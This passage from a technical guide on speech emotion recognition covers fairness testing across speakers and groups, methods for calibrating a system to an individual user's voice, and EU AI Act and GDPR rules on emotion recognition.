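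A different microphone can change the measurements even when the speaker hasn't changed. Derington and colleagues test for this with 5,000 sentences, each recorded on several devices at once. They compare the model's predictions for the headset recording with those for a mobile phone and a boundary microphone, which sits on a surface such as a table. As an example of a passing threshold, they suggest that at least 80% of the predictions should stay the same.

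Background noise reduces accuracy mainly when it is loud. Adding human sounds other than speech at the same power as the voice lowered the arousal CCC of Wagner and colleagues' best model by .25. When the sounds were 20 decibels quieter, it fell by only .01.

### Mistakes by the model and bias in the labels

Suppose a model classifies a calm caller with a naturally tense voice as angry. An ordinary test compares the model's output with listeners' labels, so it counts this as an error if the listeners labelled the caller calm, but as correct if they also heard anger. A model can therefore score well for a group of speakers while reproducing the listeners' prejudices about them.

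The choice of listeners can change the labels considerably. In *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, Chien and Lee (2023) compared IEMOCAP's majority labels with the answers of its male and female raters.

| Voted label | Men's answer matched | Women's answer matched |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 35% |
| Happiness | 92% | 81% |
| Anger | 91% | 51% |
| Sadness | 86% | 54% |
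| Frustration | 29% | 76% |
| All five | 81% | 60% |

IEMOCAP had only two male and four female raters, so these differences may reflect the habits of a few people. In BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin corpus with 30 male and 59 female raters, the overall figures were much closer and in the opposite order, at 64% for men and 70% for women. However, more raters do not remove a bias that most of them share.

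A builder can look for a shared bias by asking some speakers how they felt, or by having people with the same accent or condition as the speakers label the clips again. Reporting how often raters agreed about each group's speech also helps, because if they agree less about older speakers, the model's score for those speakers will probably be lower even if the model is no worse at judging them.

### Equal groups and unequal individuals

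Two groups can have the same average even when individual scores differ widely. For example, if two women score .9 and .3 and two men score .6 each, both groups average .6.

In *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework*, Chou, Chien and colleagues at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan studied the effect of correcting only the group difference. They trained models on MSP-Podcast with an added penalty when average predictions differed between genders or between speakers. In another version, software grouped similar-sounding clips, so training did not require speakers' identities. The table gives their results for arousal, converted to the usual 7-point scale. The middle columns show the average distance of a speaker's or gender's mean from the overall mean.

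| Source of arousal scores | Between speakers | Between genders | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' ratings | 0.37 | 0.04 | |
| Model without a penalty | 0.52 | 0.09 | .511 |
| Penalty on gender differences | 0.51 | 0.09 | .509 |
| Penalty on speaker differences | 0.38 | 0.09 | .502 |
| Penalty on differences between voice groups | 0.39 | 0.09 | .501 |

The model exaggerated differences between speakers. The penalty on speaker differences reduced them to nearly the level in the listeners' ratings, with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty on gender differences barely changed them, but on IEMOCAP it increased them by 34 to 51%, depending on the scale. However, the IEMOCAP test used the same ten speakers as the training data.

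These figures are average predictions, so they don't measure how often the model is right about each person. Zero difference between speakers would also be the wrong target, because some people do sound livelier than others.

Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, report a clearer conflict between the two kinds of fairness. They trained models to ignore differences between male and female raters' judgements, and measured group fairness by whether the predictions were independent of rater gender. For individual fairness, they checked whether the prediction for each clip was consistent with those for the 20 clips most similar to it. As the models became fairer between groups, consistency generally fell, by less than 4% on IEMOCAP but by up to about 20% on BIIC-Podcast. They attribute the larger loss to BIIC-Podcast's many raters, whose opinions varied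 more. Because their group measure concerns the people who labelled the speech, the result does not show that treating male and female speakers equally must harm individuals.

*Only Subsets Matters* (2026) describes an attempt to achieve both aims. Training first reduces bias related to the speaker's gender, and a later adjustment makes the answers for similar clips more consistent. Most clips benefited from the two steps. Those that remained difficult had unusual emotion ratings and highly variable sound, and came disproportionately from particular people. Builders should therefore correct group gaps but check individual scores before and after, because the correction may do nothing for the worst-served speakers or may make their results worse. (How far adapting the system to each user closes the gaps is the subject of the next section.)

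### What a test report should contain

A test report should show the distribution of scores across speakers, preferably as a chart with one point per person, along with the median and G. It should also give the number of clips per speaker, the minimum required for inclusion, and the average score of the lowest-scoring tenth of speakers. If the builder uses the same clips to pick that tenth and to score it, the average will be too low because some speakers will have scored badly by chance. The builder can avoid this by using half of each person's clips to pick the tenth and the other half to score it.

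Results for each group should include the number of speakers and a margin of uncertainty. The following invented example assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of .20, as they did in Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's test on MSP-Podcast.

| Group | Speakers | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | .55 | .52–.58 |
| Women | 100 | .56 | .52–.60 |
| Men | 100 | .54 | .50–.58 |
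| Aged over 65 | 12 | .45 | .32–.58 |

The older speakers' score is ten points below the average, but this could be chance because there were only 12 of them. The builder should recruit more older speakers before concluding that the model is equally accurate or less accurate for them. Measuring the gap between two groups to within five points takes about 125 speakers in each. Collecting more clips from the same 12 people would not solve the problem, nor would calculating a confidence interval as if every clip were independent. A common way to calculate the interval is to resample whole speakers many times and measure how much the result varies.

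*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, lists worst-case disparity among the standard measures. This measure can reveal a badly served group that an average would hide, but the more groups a builder compares, the larger the worst gap will be by chance. Derington and colleagues estimate the size of these chance gaps by simulating models that answer at random. In 1,000 simulations with three groups of 600 clips each, a group's average output differed by less than .025 on a scale from 0 to 1. For about 30 accent groups with 60 clips each, they allow a difference of .075. They treat a larger gap as a sign that the model is probably unfair, but do not treat a smaller one as proof that it is fair.

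## Adapting the system to one user

Speaker calibration means adjusting a system to one person, and it may help users whom a general model serves badly. Some methods need only the user's ordinary speech, while others need recordings with emotion labels. (A later section covers how a company can obtain either.)

### A speaker baseline

Suppose two people each say a sentence at an average pitch of 140 Hz. One usually speaks at 110 Hz and the other at 210 Hz. In semitones, the sentences differ from their usual pitch by

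12 · log2(140 / 110) = +4.2

12 · log2(140 / 210) = −7.0

The 110 Hz speaker's pitch has risen almost as much as the actors' pitch did for anger in Geng and colleagues' study. The 210 Hz speaker's pitch has dropped so far that emotion is an unlikely cause. A guest may be talking, or the pitch tracker may have reported more than half of the frames an octave too low.

Whether 4.2 semitones is a large rise depends on how much the person's pitch normally varies. A z-score takes this into account:

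z = (x − m) / d

Here x is the measurement for one utterance, m is the speaker's usual value, and d is the standard deviation of the speaker's measurements around m. If d is 2 semitones for the 110 Hz speaker, z is 2.1. For someone whose pitch varies more, with a d of 4 semitones, the same rise gives a z of about 1, which is unremarkable. If d is 3.5 semitones for the 210 Hz speaker, z is −2.0. Z-scores also put pitch, loudness and speaking rate on one scale, so a model can combine them.

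A z-score above 2 is too common to be treated as an alarm by itself. If ordinary utterances follow a bell curve, about one in 44 will score that high, or roughly one a day for someone who speaks to an assistant 50 times a day. If a speaker's voice is so flat that d is only 0.4 semitones, a small tracking error can produce a large z-score, so it makes sense to set a minimum for d, such as one semitone.

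The user's mean pitch m and standard deviation d should be calculated from neutral speech, as Busso, Mariooryad and colleagues (2013) argue in *Iterative Feature Normalization Scheme for Automatic Emotion Detection from Speech*. Suppose a person's neutral utterances have a d of 1.5 semitones and their angry ones average 4.8 semitones higher. A typical angry utterance then has a z of 3.2, meaning it is 3.2 standard deviations above the neutral mean. If a quarter of the baseline utterances are angry, m rises by 1.2 semitones and d grows to about 2.6, so the same utterance has a z of only 1.4. The system would therefore lose the most sensitivity to anger in users who are angry most often.

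A product rarely has labels showing which of a new user's utterances are neutral. Busso and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline in a loop. An emotion detector picks out the utterances that seem neutral, and the program calculates m and d from those, standardises all the utterances, and runs the detector again. The loop stops when few of the detector's labels change.

In *A Personalized Emotion Recognition System Using an Unsupervised Feature Adaptation Scheme*, Rahman and Busso (2012) tried adapting an emotion detector to one speaker. They had trained the detector on the IEMOCAP corpus, and they tested the adaptation on 90 minutes of talks and interviews by a Hollywood actress, recorded between the ages of 15 and 30. They cut her speech into 837 five-second segments, and three students rated how emotional each sounded.

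| | Without a baseline | With a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral segments called emotional, of 738 | 503 | 122 |
| Emotional segments detected, of 99 | 69 | 56 |
| "Emotional" answers that were correct | 12% | 31% |
| Unweighted average recall | 50.8% | 70.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and the detector actually missed more emotional segments than before. (The paper gives the original precision as 36.3%, but that is the overall accuracy. The counts in its own table imply 12%.)

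A baseline will usually help less than it did for the actress. Without one, the detector did no better than guessing on her recordings, probably because they differed from IEMOCAP in microphone and room as well as in voice. In a test within IEMOCAP, where those conditions were the same for everyone, the loop raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 71.8%. Even a baseline calculated from correctly labelled neutral speech reached 72.8%. The program also used all 90 minutes to calculate the actress's baseline, which a product cannot do on the first day.

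*Real-time Speech Emotion Recognition Based on Syllable-Level Feature Extraction* (2022) reports that starting without any baseline can reduce accuracy by up to 30% when the new speech differs from the training data. Separate baselines for each speaker gave the best results in the paper, though it describes those results as inconclusive.

For pitch, however, a few utterances are already much better than none. A builder can start from the average of the training speakers and give the user's own average a weight of

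w = n / (n + d² / D²)

where n is the number of utterances and D is the standard deviation of usual pitch between people. If d is 2 semitones and D is 4, the user's own speech gets a weight of 80% after one utterance and 94% after four. The weight rises quickly because people differ from each other much more than each person varies. Estimating d takes longer. With ten utterances it is typically off by about a quarter, and with 50 by about a tenth. These calculations assume independent utterances, but ten commands from one afternoon share the same mood, microphone and sore throat.

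### Adapting a neural model without labels

A speech encoder takes in a waveform, so there is no list of measurements to standardise. The builder can instead give the model a few recordings of the user and train it to make use of them. For Triantafyllopoulos, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring speaker enrolment for few-shot personalisation in emotional vocalisation prediction*, these were two enrolment utterances without emotion labels. A second network, the enrolment encoder, turned them into a set of weights a, which adjusted each number z in the emotion encoder's vector:

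new z = z · (1 + a)

The system gives more weight to numbers that are especially informative for the speaker. With this weighting, the average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) over ten emotions rose from .634 to .650. The recordings were laughs, gasps and similar sounds from 1,702 people, so the result may not apply to speech.

The opposite approach is to remove information about the speaker. Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker Normalization for Self-Supervised Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained HuBERT to recognise emotion while making it harder for another classifier to identify the speaker from its vectors. On IEMOCAP speakers outside the training data, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.2%. But when Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues removed speaker information from their emotion encoder, its CCC on validation data fell from .645 to .608. The number of speakers may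 explain the difference. IEMOCAP has only ten, so a model can easily learn their individual habits by mistake, and removing speaker information prevents this. With many speakers, that mistake is less likely, and removing speaker information may also remove information that helps the model interpret a voice.

Another method borrows information from similar people. Tran, Yin and Soleymani (2023), in *Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition*, gave HuBERT an extra vector for each training speaker and continued its pretraining on podcasts. For a new speaker, the program finds the training speaker whose recordings have the most similar vectors, and uses that person's extra vector. It can then adjust the model's estimates to match the ratings that similar speakers received:

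new y = (y − μ) / σ · σ_s + μ_s

Here y is an estimate, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's estimates for the new speaker, and μ_s and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of listeners' ratings of similar speakers. Suppose the model's arousal estimates for a user average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while ratings of similar speakers have a standard deviation of 0.8. Correcting only the spread doubles each estimate's distance from 4.0, so an estimate of 4.6 becomes 5.2.

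Tran and colleagues tested the method on 62 new speakers and averaged the CCC over them.

| | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | .263 | .290 |
| More pretraining, no speaker vectors | .267 | .306 |
| More pretraining with speaker vectors | .280 | .322 |
| Speaker vectors and corrected spread | .294 | .332 |

About half of the improvement in valence prediction from pretraining with speaker vectors also appeared without those vectors, so that half was not due to personalisation. Correcting the mean was less reliable than correcting the spread, and often lowered the score for speakers whose unlabelled recordings were used in pretraining. Similar-sounding people are apparently a better guide to how widely someone's emotions range than to their usual emotional level.

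The vectors can also help predict which users need calibration. Among the MSP-Podcast test speakers, the further a person's vectors were from the training data, the worse the arousal estimates tended to be, with a correlation of −.71. A builder could measure this distance without emotion labels and offer calibration first to the users with the most unusual voices.

### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes a model or corrects its answers while people are using it, without labels or the original training recordings. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) compares 11 such methods, all starting from the same fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model. The table gives accuracy after adapting to individual speakers.

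| | IEMOCAP | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Average of six methods that minimise uncertainty | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Average of two methods that train on the model's own answers | 66.9% | 71.1% |
| Best method, FOA | 67.6% | 73.8% |

FOA's gain of 1.3 points on RAVDESS corresponds to three more correct clips out of 240, so it may be luck.

Minimising uncertainty suits tasks with one right answer. It reduces the entropy of the model's probabilities:

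H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

For the car owner's sentence, a model that reproduces the five annotators' split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.95, while the overconfident model that assigned 0.98 to "annoyed" has an entropy of 0.11. Minimising entropy therefore pushes the model towards the overconfidence that soft labels were meant to prevent. If the model mistakes a user's tense but calm voice for anger, training it on its own answers can similarly reinforce the mistake.

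FOA leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a few adjustable vectors to its input. It tries different values for these vectors and keeps the ones that reduce the model's uncertainty and bring the average and spread of the encoder's vectors closer to those of the training speech. Matching the average and spread is similar to what a z-score does for pitch. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is why FOA was the best method for adapting to individuals.

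Even FOA may do worse in a product than in this test. Each RAVDESS actor performs a planned range of emotions, so the average of an actor's clips is a reasonable reference. A real user may be miserable all day, and aligning that day's average with the training data could remove the signs of misery. The methods also processed 32 clips at a time, whereas an assistant usually has to answer after one. *EMO-TTA* (2025) describes a method that would suit a private device better. It updates its estimate of how the emotions are distributed after each clip, without retraining the model or storing earlier recordings.

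Test-time adaptation helped more when the training and test recordings differed more. For a model trained on IEMOCAP and tested on RAVDESS, the best method raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%. Adaptation is therefore more promising for handling a new type of recording than for handling fine differences between people.

### One labelled clip for each emotion

A model can learn what a user sounds like when angry from labelled recordings of that user, called enrolment utterances. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller gave a model one such clip per emotion from each speaker. The model compares the new utterance's vector with those of the enrolment clips and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. It then adds the weighted average of the enrolment vectors to the new utterance's vector and classifies the result. If a speaker has no clip for an emotion, the model gets silence instead.

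The table compares the general model with versions given either a neutral clip only or a clip of every class. All scores except the Gini coefficient are unweighted average recall (UAR).

| | General model | Neutral clip | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO, two classes, all clips | .677 | .680 | .718 |
| FAU-AIBO, five classes, all clips | .443 | .424 | .452 |
| FAU-AIBO, five classes, worst child | .053 | .214 | .189 |
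| FAU-AIBO, five classes, best child | .806 | .614 | .576 |
| MSP-Podcast, all clips | .567 | .510 | .563 |
| MSP-Podcast, mean over speakers | .438 | .361 | .479 |
| MSP-Podcast, Gini coefficient | .242 | .233 | .201 |

On MSP-Podcast, calibrating with examples of every emotion raised the average speaker's score by four points but hardly changed the pooled score across all clips. A builder who looked only at the pooled score would conclude that calibration had no effect. But the worst podcast speaker still scored zero, and in the five-class test the best child's score fell by 23 points. Scores therefore became more equal partly because they fell for people whom the general model had served well.

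The paper describes the neutral-only version as better than the general model, but in the table it is better on only some measures. On MSP-Podcast it lowered the average speaker's score by almost eight points, though the Gini coefficient improved slightly.

### NTT's study of 800 speakers

The largest of these tests of labelled examples comes from the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. For *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025) recorded 800 native Japanese speakers, from teenagers to people in their seventies. Each spoke 50 utterances in each of seven emotions, for a total of 280,000 recordings. The sentences were unrelated to the emotions, so a model could not infer the emotion from the words. The training data included about 640 speakers and the test data 79.

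The model combines a speech encoder with a fairly small language model. In use, its input contains an instruction, up to seven of the user's labeled recordings, and the new utterance. The model adapts by in-context learning, which means it picks up a task or pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. Adding a user requires only storing a few clips, and deleting them removes the calibration.

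Ihori and colleagues trained the model to use such examples in two stages. They first trained it on single utterances, then added between zero and seven recordings by the same speaker, chosen at random regardless of emotion. The table gives the UAR for each speaker. Guessing would score .143.

| Model and examples | Average speaker | Worst speaker | Best speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without examples | .675 | .403 | .874 |
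| Trained with one neutral clip | .680 | .400 | .897 |
| Trained with 0–7 clips, given none | .664 | .374 | .900 |
| Given one | .698 | .411 | .911 |
| Given three | .732 | .446 | .949 |
| Given five | .747 | .454 | .954 |
| Given seven, one per emotion | .757 | .471 | .957 |

Seven examples, perhaps a minute of recording, raised the average from .675 to .757. The first two provided more than half of the improvement over the same model with no examples. A conventional classifier given an example of every emotion, following Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller, reached .626, compared with .550 without examples.

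The worst-served speaker's score rose only from .403 to .471, so the system still got that person's emotion wrong more than half the time. The best speaker gained slightly more, and the gap between best and worst widened a little. Calibration helped people in general, but it did not rescue those with the greatest need. (The worst speaker may be a different person in each row.)

Clips of different emotions helped more than clips of the same emotion. Four neutral clips gave an average of .699, hardly better than one, while four clips of different emotions gave .738. The user does not need to provide an example of the emotion the system will later have to recognise. Four clips of other emotions still gave an average of .726, so the model was learning something about how the person expresses emotion in general.

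Builders should train the model with varying numbers of example clips, because some users will skip part of the set-up. A model that always received seven clips in training scored .764 when given seven but only .563 when given one, well below a model that used none.

These results probably overstate what a product would achieve. The speakers wore headset microphones in a quiet conference room and were told to speak as clearly as possible so that their emotions came across. A user's enrolment recordings would often come from a different room and month than the speech the system analyses. Ihori and colleagues also did not report a test with another speaker's examples, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using the speaker's own.

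### Giving examples to an ordinary speech language model

Putting a user's labelled clips into the prompt of an existing speech language model may not give the same benefit. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave six models one to eight examples for several tasks, including emotion recognition. The examples made the models much better at answering in the required format but did not reliably improve their accuracy. Further tests, including one with shuffled labels, indicated that the models used the examples mainly to learn which answers were allowed.

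The test shows that a product cannot count on a model using the link between an example clip and its label. NTT's model was specially trained to use that link. The test did not measure personalisation directly, because the examples came from a different corpus and therefore from other speakers.

Some newer models can learn to link sounds to labels from a few examples when the sounds are easy to tell apart. In *AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model had to learn arbitrary names for two percussive sounds and then name the sounds in a sequence of three. With five examples, Qwen3-Omni got 89% of the sequences right, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. When the examples were recordings of a machine running normally or with a fault, it got 55%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Telling a user's ordinary voice from a slightly annoyed one is more like the machine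 task, since the source is the same and the difference is subtle. The model was also very poor at estimating how long a sound lasted, so examples probably wouldn't teach it a user's normal speaking rate.

### Fine-tuning on one to three clips per emotion

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its input. *Audio2Face-3D* (Chung, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA does this for software that animates faces from speech. A user supplies one to three labelled clips for each of six emotions, and training takes a few seconds to a few minutes on a modern graphics processor. In a test with two clips per emotion, accuracy improved for 19 of 20 speakers, by 10% on average. Accuracy fell for the remaining speaker, which the paper attributes to an unlucky random choice of clips.

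NTT's and NVIDIA's approaches produced roughly similar gains, but they were tested with different speakers, emotions and models, so the results do not show which is better. Fine-tuning works with an ordinary classifier and adds no audio to each request. However, it requires a separate set of weights for each user, though low-rank adapters can keep these small. A bad training example also affects every later answer until someone retrains the model.

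NVIDIA also tried a lighter method. The program joins one neutral clip to each new utterance, with two seconds of silence between them, and a model trained on such pairs classifies the result. For each set of recordings, the table compares this method with whichever of two general models did better.

| Recordings | General model | With a neutral clip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own test speakers | 69% | 79% |
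| TESS, acted | 86% | 92% |
| SAVEE, acted | 66% | 74% |
| IEMOCAP, acted conversation | 46% | 44% |

A single neutral clip helped a lot in three of these tests, but not on IEMOCAP, whose speech is the most like conversation. It also lowered the scores on podcasts in Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller's test and raised the score of NTT's speech language model by only half a point. This may be because actors performing "neutral" sound much the same each time, whereas ordinary neutral speech varies with the topic and the listener, so one clip is a poor estimate of how someone usually sounds. If a user is willing to make only one recording, it should probably not be a neutral sentence, since the system can collect neutral speech during normal use.

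### How calibration fails

**The baseline comes from a bad week.** Suppose the car owner usually speaks at 170 Hz but sets up the assistant during a miserable week, when they speak at 160 Hz. The system will treat the low mood as normal. When the owner feels better, their ordinary speech will be about a semitone above the baseline, and the system may classify it as excited. If the low mood returns, the system will not detect it. The loop that searches for neutral speech does not solve this, because it has only that week's speech to choose from.

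If a user's baseline was recorded when their voice was not typical, later z-scores will be nearly all on one side of zero. Over several ordinary weeks, they should average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. To avoid this problem, the system can collect the baseline over many days and treat it as provisional until then.

Many systems update a user's baseline a little every day to keep up with ageing and new microphones, but this also makes lasting changes in the voice harder to detect. Suppose the baseline closes half the gap between itself and the user's current pitch each week. If the user's pitch falls by 2 semitones and stays there, it will be only 1 semitone below the baseline after a week and 0.1 after a month. A gradual decline is even harder to detect. If pitch falls by 0.05 semitones a day, the user will be 3 semitones lower after two months, but never more than about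 half a semitone below the moving baseline.

A second, fixed baseline reveals a change in how the user sounds but not its cause, which could be depression, a throat condition or a new phone. If the background noise or the balance of frequencies changed on the same day as the pitch, the microphone is a likely cause.

If the 110 Hz and 210 Hz speakers share a device and use it equally often, their joint baseline will be 152 Hz. With a standard deviation of 2 semitones for each person, the combined value of d will be about 5.9. The 110 Hz speaker's excited sentence at 140 Hz then has a z of −0.2 instead of 2.1, so it looks ordinary. When both speak normally, the 110 Hz speaker will seem subdued and the 210 Hz speaker will seem lively.

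When two people share a system, a chart of pitch will usually show two separate peaks, though similar voices may produce only one. The system then needs a separate profile for each person, which requires either a sign-in or software that recognises speakers. That software need not be perfect, since Busso and colleagues found that their baselines were not sensitive to mistakes in assigning speech to speakers. Recognising people by voice does have legal consequences. A guest should get the general model, not the owner's calibration.

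Some of the user's labelled examples may be wrong. A user may press "angry" after a contented sentence, or act out anger so theatrically that it sounds nothing like their real annoyance. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller warn that their method may fail if somebody supplies incorrect examples, deliberately or not. A developer can look for bad examples by removing each in turn and checking whether accuracy on the user's other clips improves. Someone should then listen to any suspicious clip, because with so few recordings an unusual but genuine expression can look like a mistake.

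### The first day, the first month and after

The numbers below are reasonable starting points that a builder should adjust after testing.

On the first day, the system should rely mainly on the general model and use its estimates only for nearly harmless actions, such as giving a shorter reply. It can start a pitch baseline using the weighting formula above, but should describe a rise in pitch as "higher than earlier today" rather than "higher than usual". It should store the original measurements and record which microphone was used, because z-scores calculated from a poor baseline cannot be corrected later without the original values.

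During the first month, the system should collect at least 50 utterances of two seconds or more, from at least ten different days. It should leave out whispers, shouts and utterances that the general model rates as clearly emotional, and use the median of the rest for m. Loudness needs a separate baseline for each microphone. At the end of the month, the system can recalculate the earlier z-scores and check them for two peaks or a steady drift.

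A baseline is enough for a product that only has to detect whether someone sounds more aroused than usual. A product that has to name emotions also needs labelled examples. These should cover different emotions and several days, and the builder should leave some out of calibration and use them for testing.

After the first month, the system should keep that baseline fixed and maintain a second one that updates slowly. If the two differ by more than a semitone, it should check whether the microphone or the speaker has changed before accepting the new level as normal. Users should be able to restart the calibration, for example after throat surgery. Labelled examples also become outdated, so a builder should test them again every few months.

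### Testing whether calibration helped this user

An average gain across users does not guarantee that calibration helped a particular person. The builder can check by running the general and calibrated versions on the same labelled clips from that user. The clips should be more recent than those used for calibration, since a test on recordings from the same afternoon would partly measure how well the system had adapted to the room's acoustics. The labels should come from listeners if the product claims to report how the user sounds, or from the user if it claims to report how they feel.

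Here is an invented result for 60 clips.

| | General version right | General version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated version right | 30 | 12 |
| Calibrated version wrong | 4 | 14 |

Calibration raised accuracy from 57% to 70%. The comparison depends only on the 16 clips on which the two versions differed, and the calibrated version was right on 12 of them. If the versions were equally good, the calibrated one would win at least 12 of the 16 about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

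Few users will label 60 clips. With 20, the result might be four wins to one, which would happen by luck 19% of the time. It therefore makes sense to use results from many users to decide whether calibration should be on by default, and to turn it off for an individual if the general version clearly does better for them. The builder should also check each emotion separately, because calibration could help the system recognize joy but make it miss distress.

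Calibrating the system with a stranger's recordings and rerunning the test is also worthwhile. If the stranger's recordings help as much as the user's own, the system has learned about the task or the microphone but not about the user. The builder could then use the same recordings for everyone, and users wouldn't need to make their own.

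## What the law allows and requires

In the European Union, a call centre may not use software that infers its employees' emotions from their voices, but it may use the same software on its customers. In the United States, the rules vary by state and often depend on whether the voice data could identify the speaker and whether the speaker is a child. This section covers rules in force or adopted as of December 2026.

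### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list the voice as one of these characteristics and give the example of a call-centre system that uses tone, pitch and volume to judge whether customers are happy or angry.

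Inferring emotion from typed text falls outside the definition because text is not biometric data. The same reasoning should apply to a system that transcribes speech and looks for annoyance only in the transcript.

Detecting a whisper or a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An assistant can therefore whisper back to someone who whispers. But if it detects that a car owner is speaking 40% faster than usual, and a language model infers that the owner is annoyed, the definition of emotion recognition probably applies. Using the label "sounds angry to most listeners" would probably count too, because the Commission treats finding an "angry attitude" as inferring an emotion.

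The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that people can easily mistake signs of these states for emotions. A program sold as a fatigue detector may therefore be partly detecting sadness.

### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The highest fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. The reasons given in the Act are the doubtful science behind such systems and the weak position of workers and students, who can't easily refuse.

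The European Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education broadly, and its therapeutic and safety exceptions narrowly. The workplace includes virtual workspaces and recruitment, and education includes admissions and pupils of any age. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the guidance, the therapeutic exception covers only certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not qualify for an exception, even as part of a wellbeing programme.

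Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to resign. The article containing the ban mentions only emotions, but the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* include intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban the same way.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers a product in which emotion recognition is a secondary feature, such as a meeting transcriber that can also report the mood. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines extends the ban to selling technology that is "capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, the footnote could cover a general speech language model sold to employers, since such a model can answer almost any question about a recording. That seems to go further than the Act, but a seller would be wise to disable questions about emotion in a workplace product.

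### Notices now and high-risk duties from 2027

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI covered by product-safety law, including some toys |

The deployer, meaning the organisation that decides to use the system and how, must inform everyone exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this includes children and that the notice must come no later than a person's first exposure. The duty applies even if the software analyses recordings afterwards. The notice can be written, spoken or an icon, but it must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities.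 One example is a pop-up before a computer game telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions. A call centre could play a spoken sentence before the conversation begins.

Data protection law requires this notice to explain why the system is analysing emotions, though the AI Act does not. Giving notice does not make a banned use legal. Breaking the duty to give notice can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

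Permitted emotion recognition systems also count as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them, will have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and state how accurate the system is. They will also have to use suitable training data and check it for bias. A company that already reports accuracy for each speaker and group will have some of the evidence it needs.

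These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies those systems later. A company that often retrains its model may therefore lose this exemption.

The Commission's transparency guidelines say that every permitted system is high-risk, while its draft high-risk guidelines leave room for the Act's exception for minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human decision. That exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating aspects of a person from personal data. Estimating how an identifiable user feels would nearly always be profiling, so this difference between the guidelines probably matters little.

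The Digital Omnibus may also help builders test for unfairness. Checking whether a model works for people with Parkinson's disease, for example, requires sensitive health data showing who has it. The amended Act allows more companies to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. They must first consider using less sensitive or synthetic data, and they must delete the sensitive data promptly after use.

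### When voice data is biometric or health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any recording or emotion score linked to an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to use either, such as consent, necessity for a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. For special categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone, it must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions. For a consumer product, that exception is usually explicit consent.

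The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as data that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. Such data belongs to a special category only if the company processes it to uniquely identify someone. The average pitch of "Fine, do it tomorrow" does not identify the speaker, but a speech encoder's vector might, because such vectors often carry information about the speaker. Using a vector only to estimate arousal should still fall outside the special category.

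If a shared assistant recognises its users by voice to choose the right calibration baseline for each, it is using voice data to identify them. Their voice profiles then become special-category data, even if the emotion scores do not. The assistant can avoid this by having users sign in and choosing the baseline from their accounts.

Lawyers disagree about which definition of biometric data the AI Act's emotion rules should use. The Act's introduction calls for interpreting the term "in the light of" the GDPR, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks the Commission disregarded this when it chose a broader definition. Under the GDPR's narrower definition, many voice systems would escape both the ban and the high-risk duties because they do not identify anyone. The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail, since few emotion recognisers need to identify people and the narrower definition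 would leave the ban with little to cover. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

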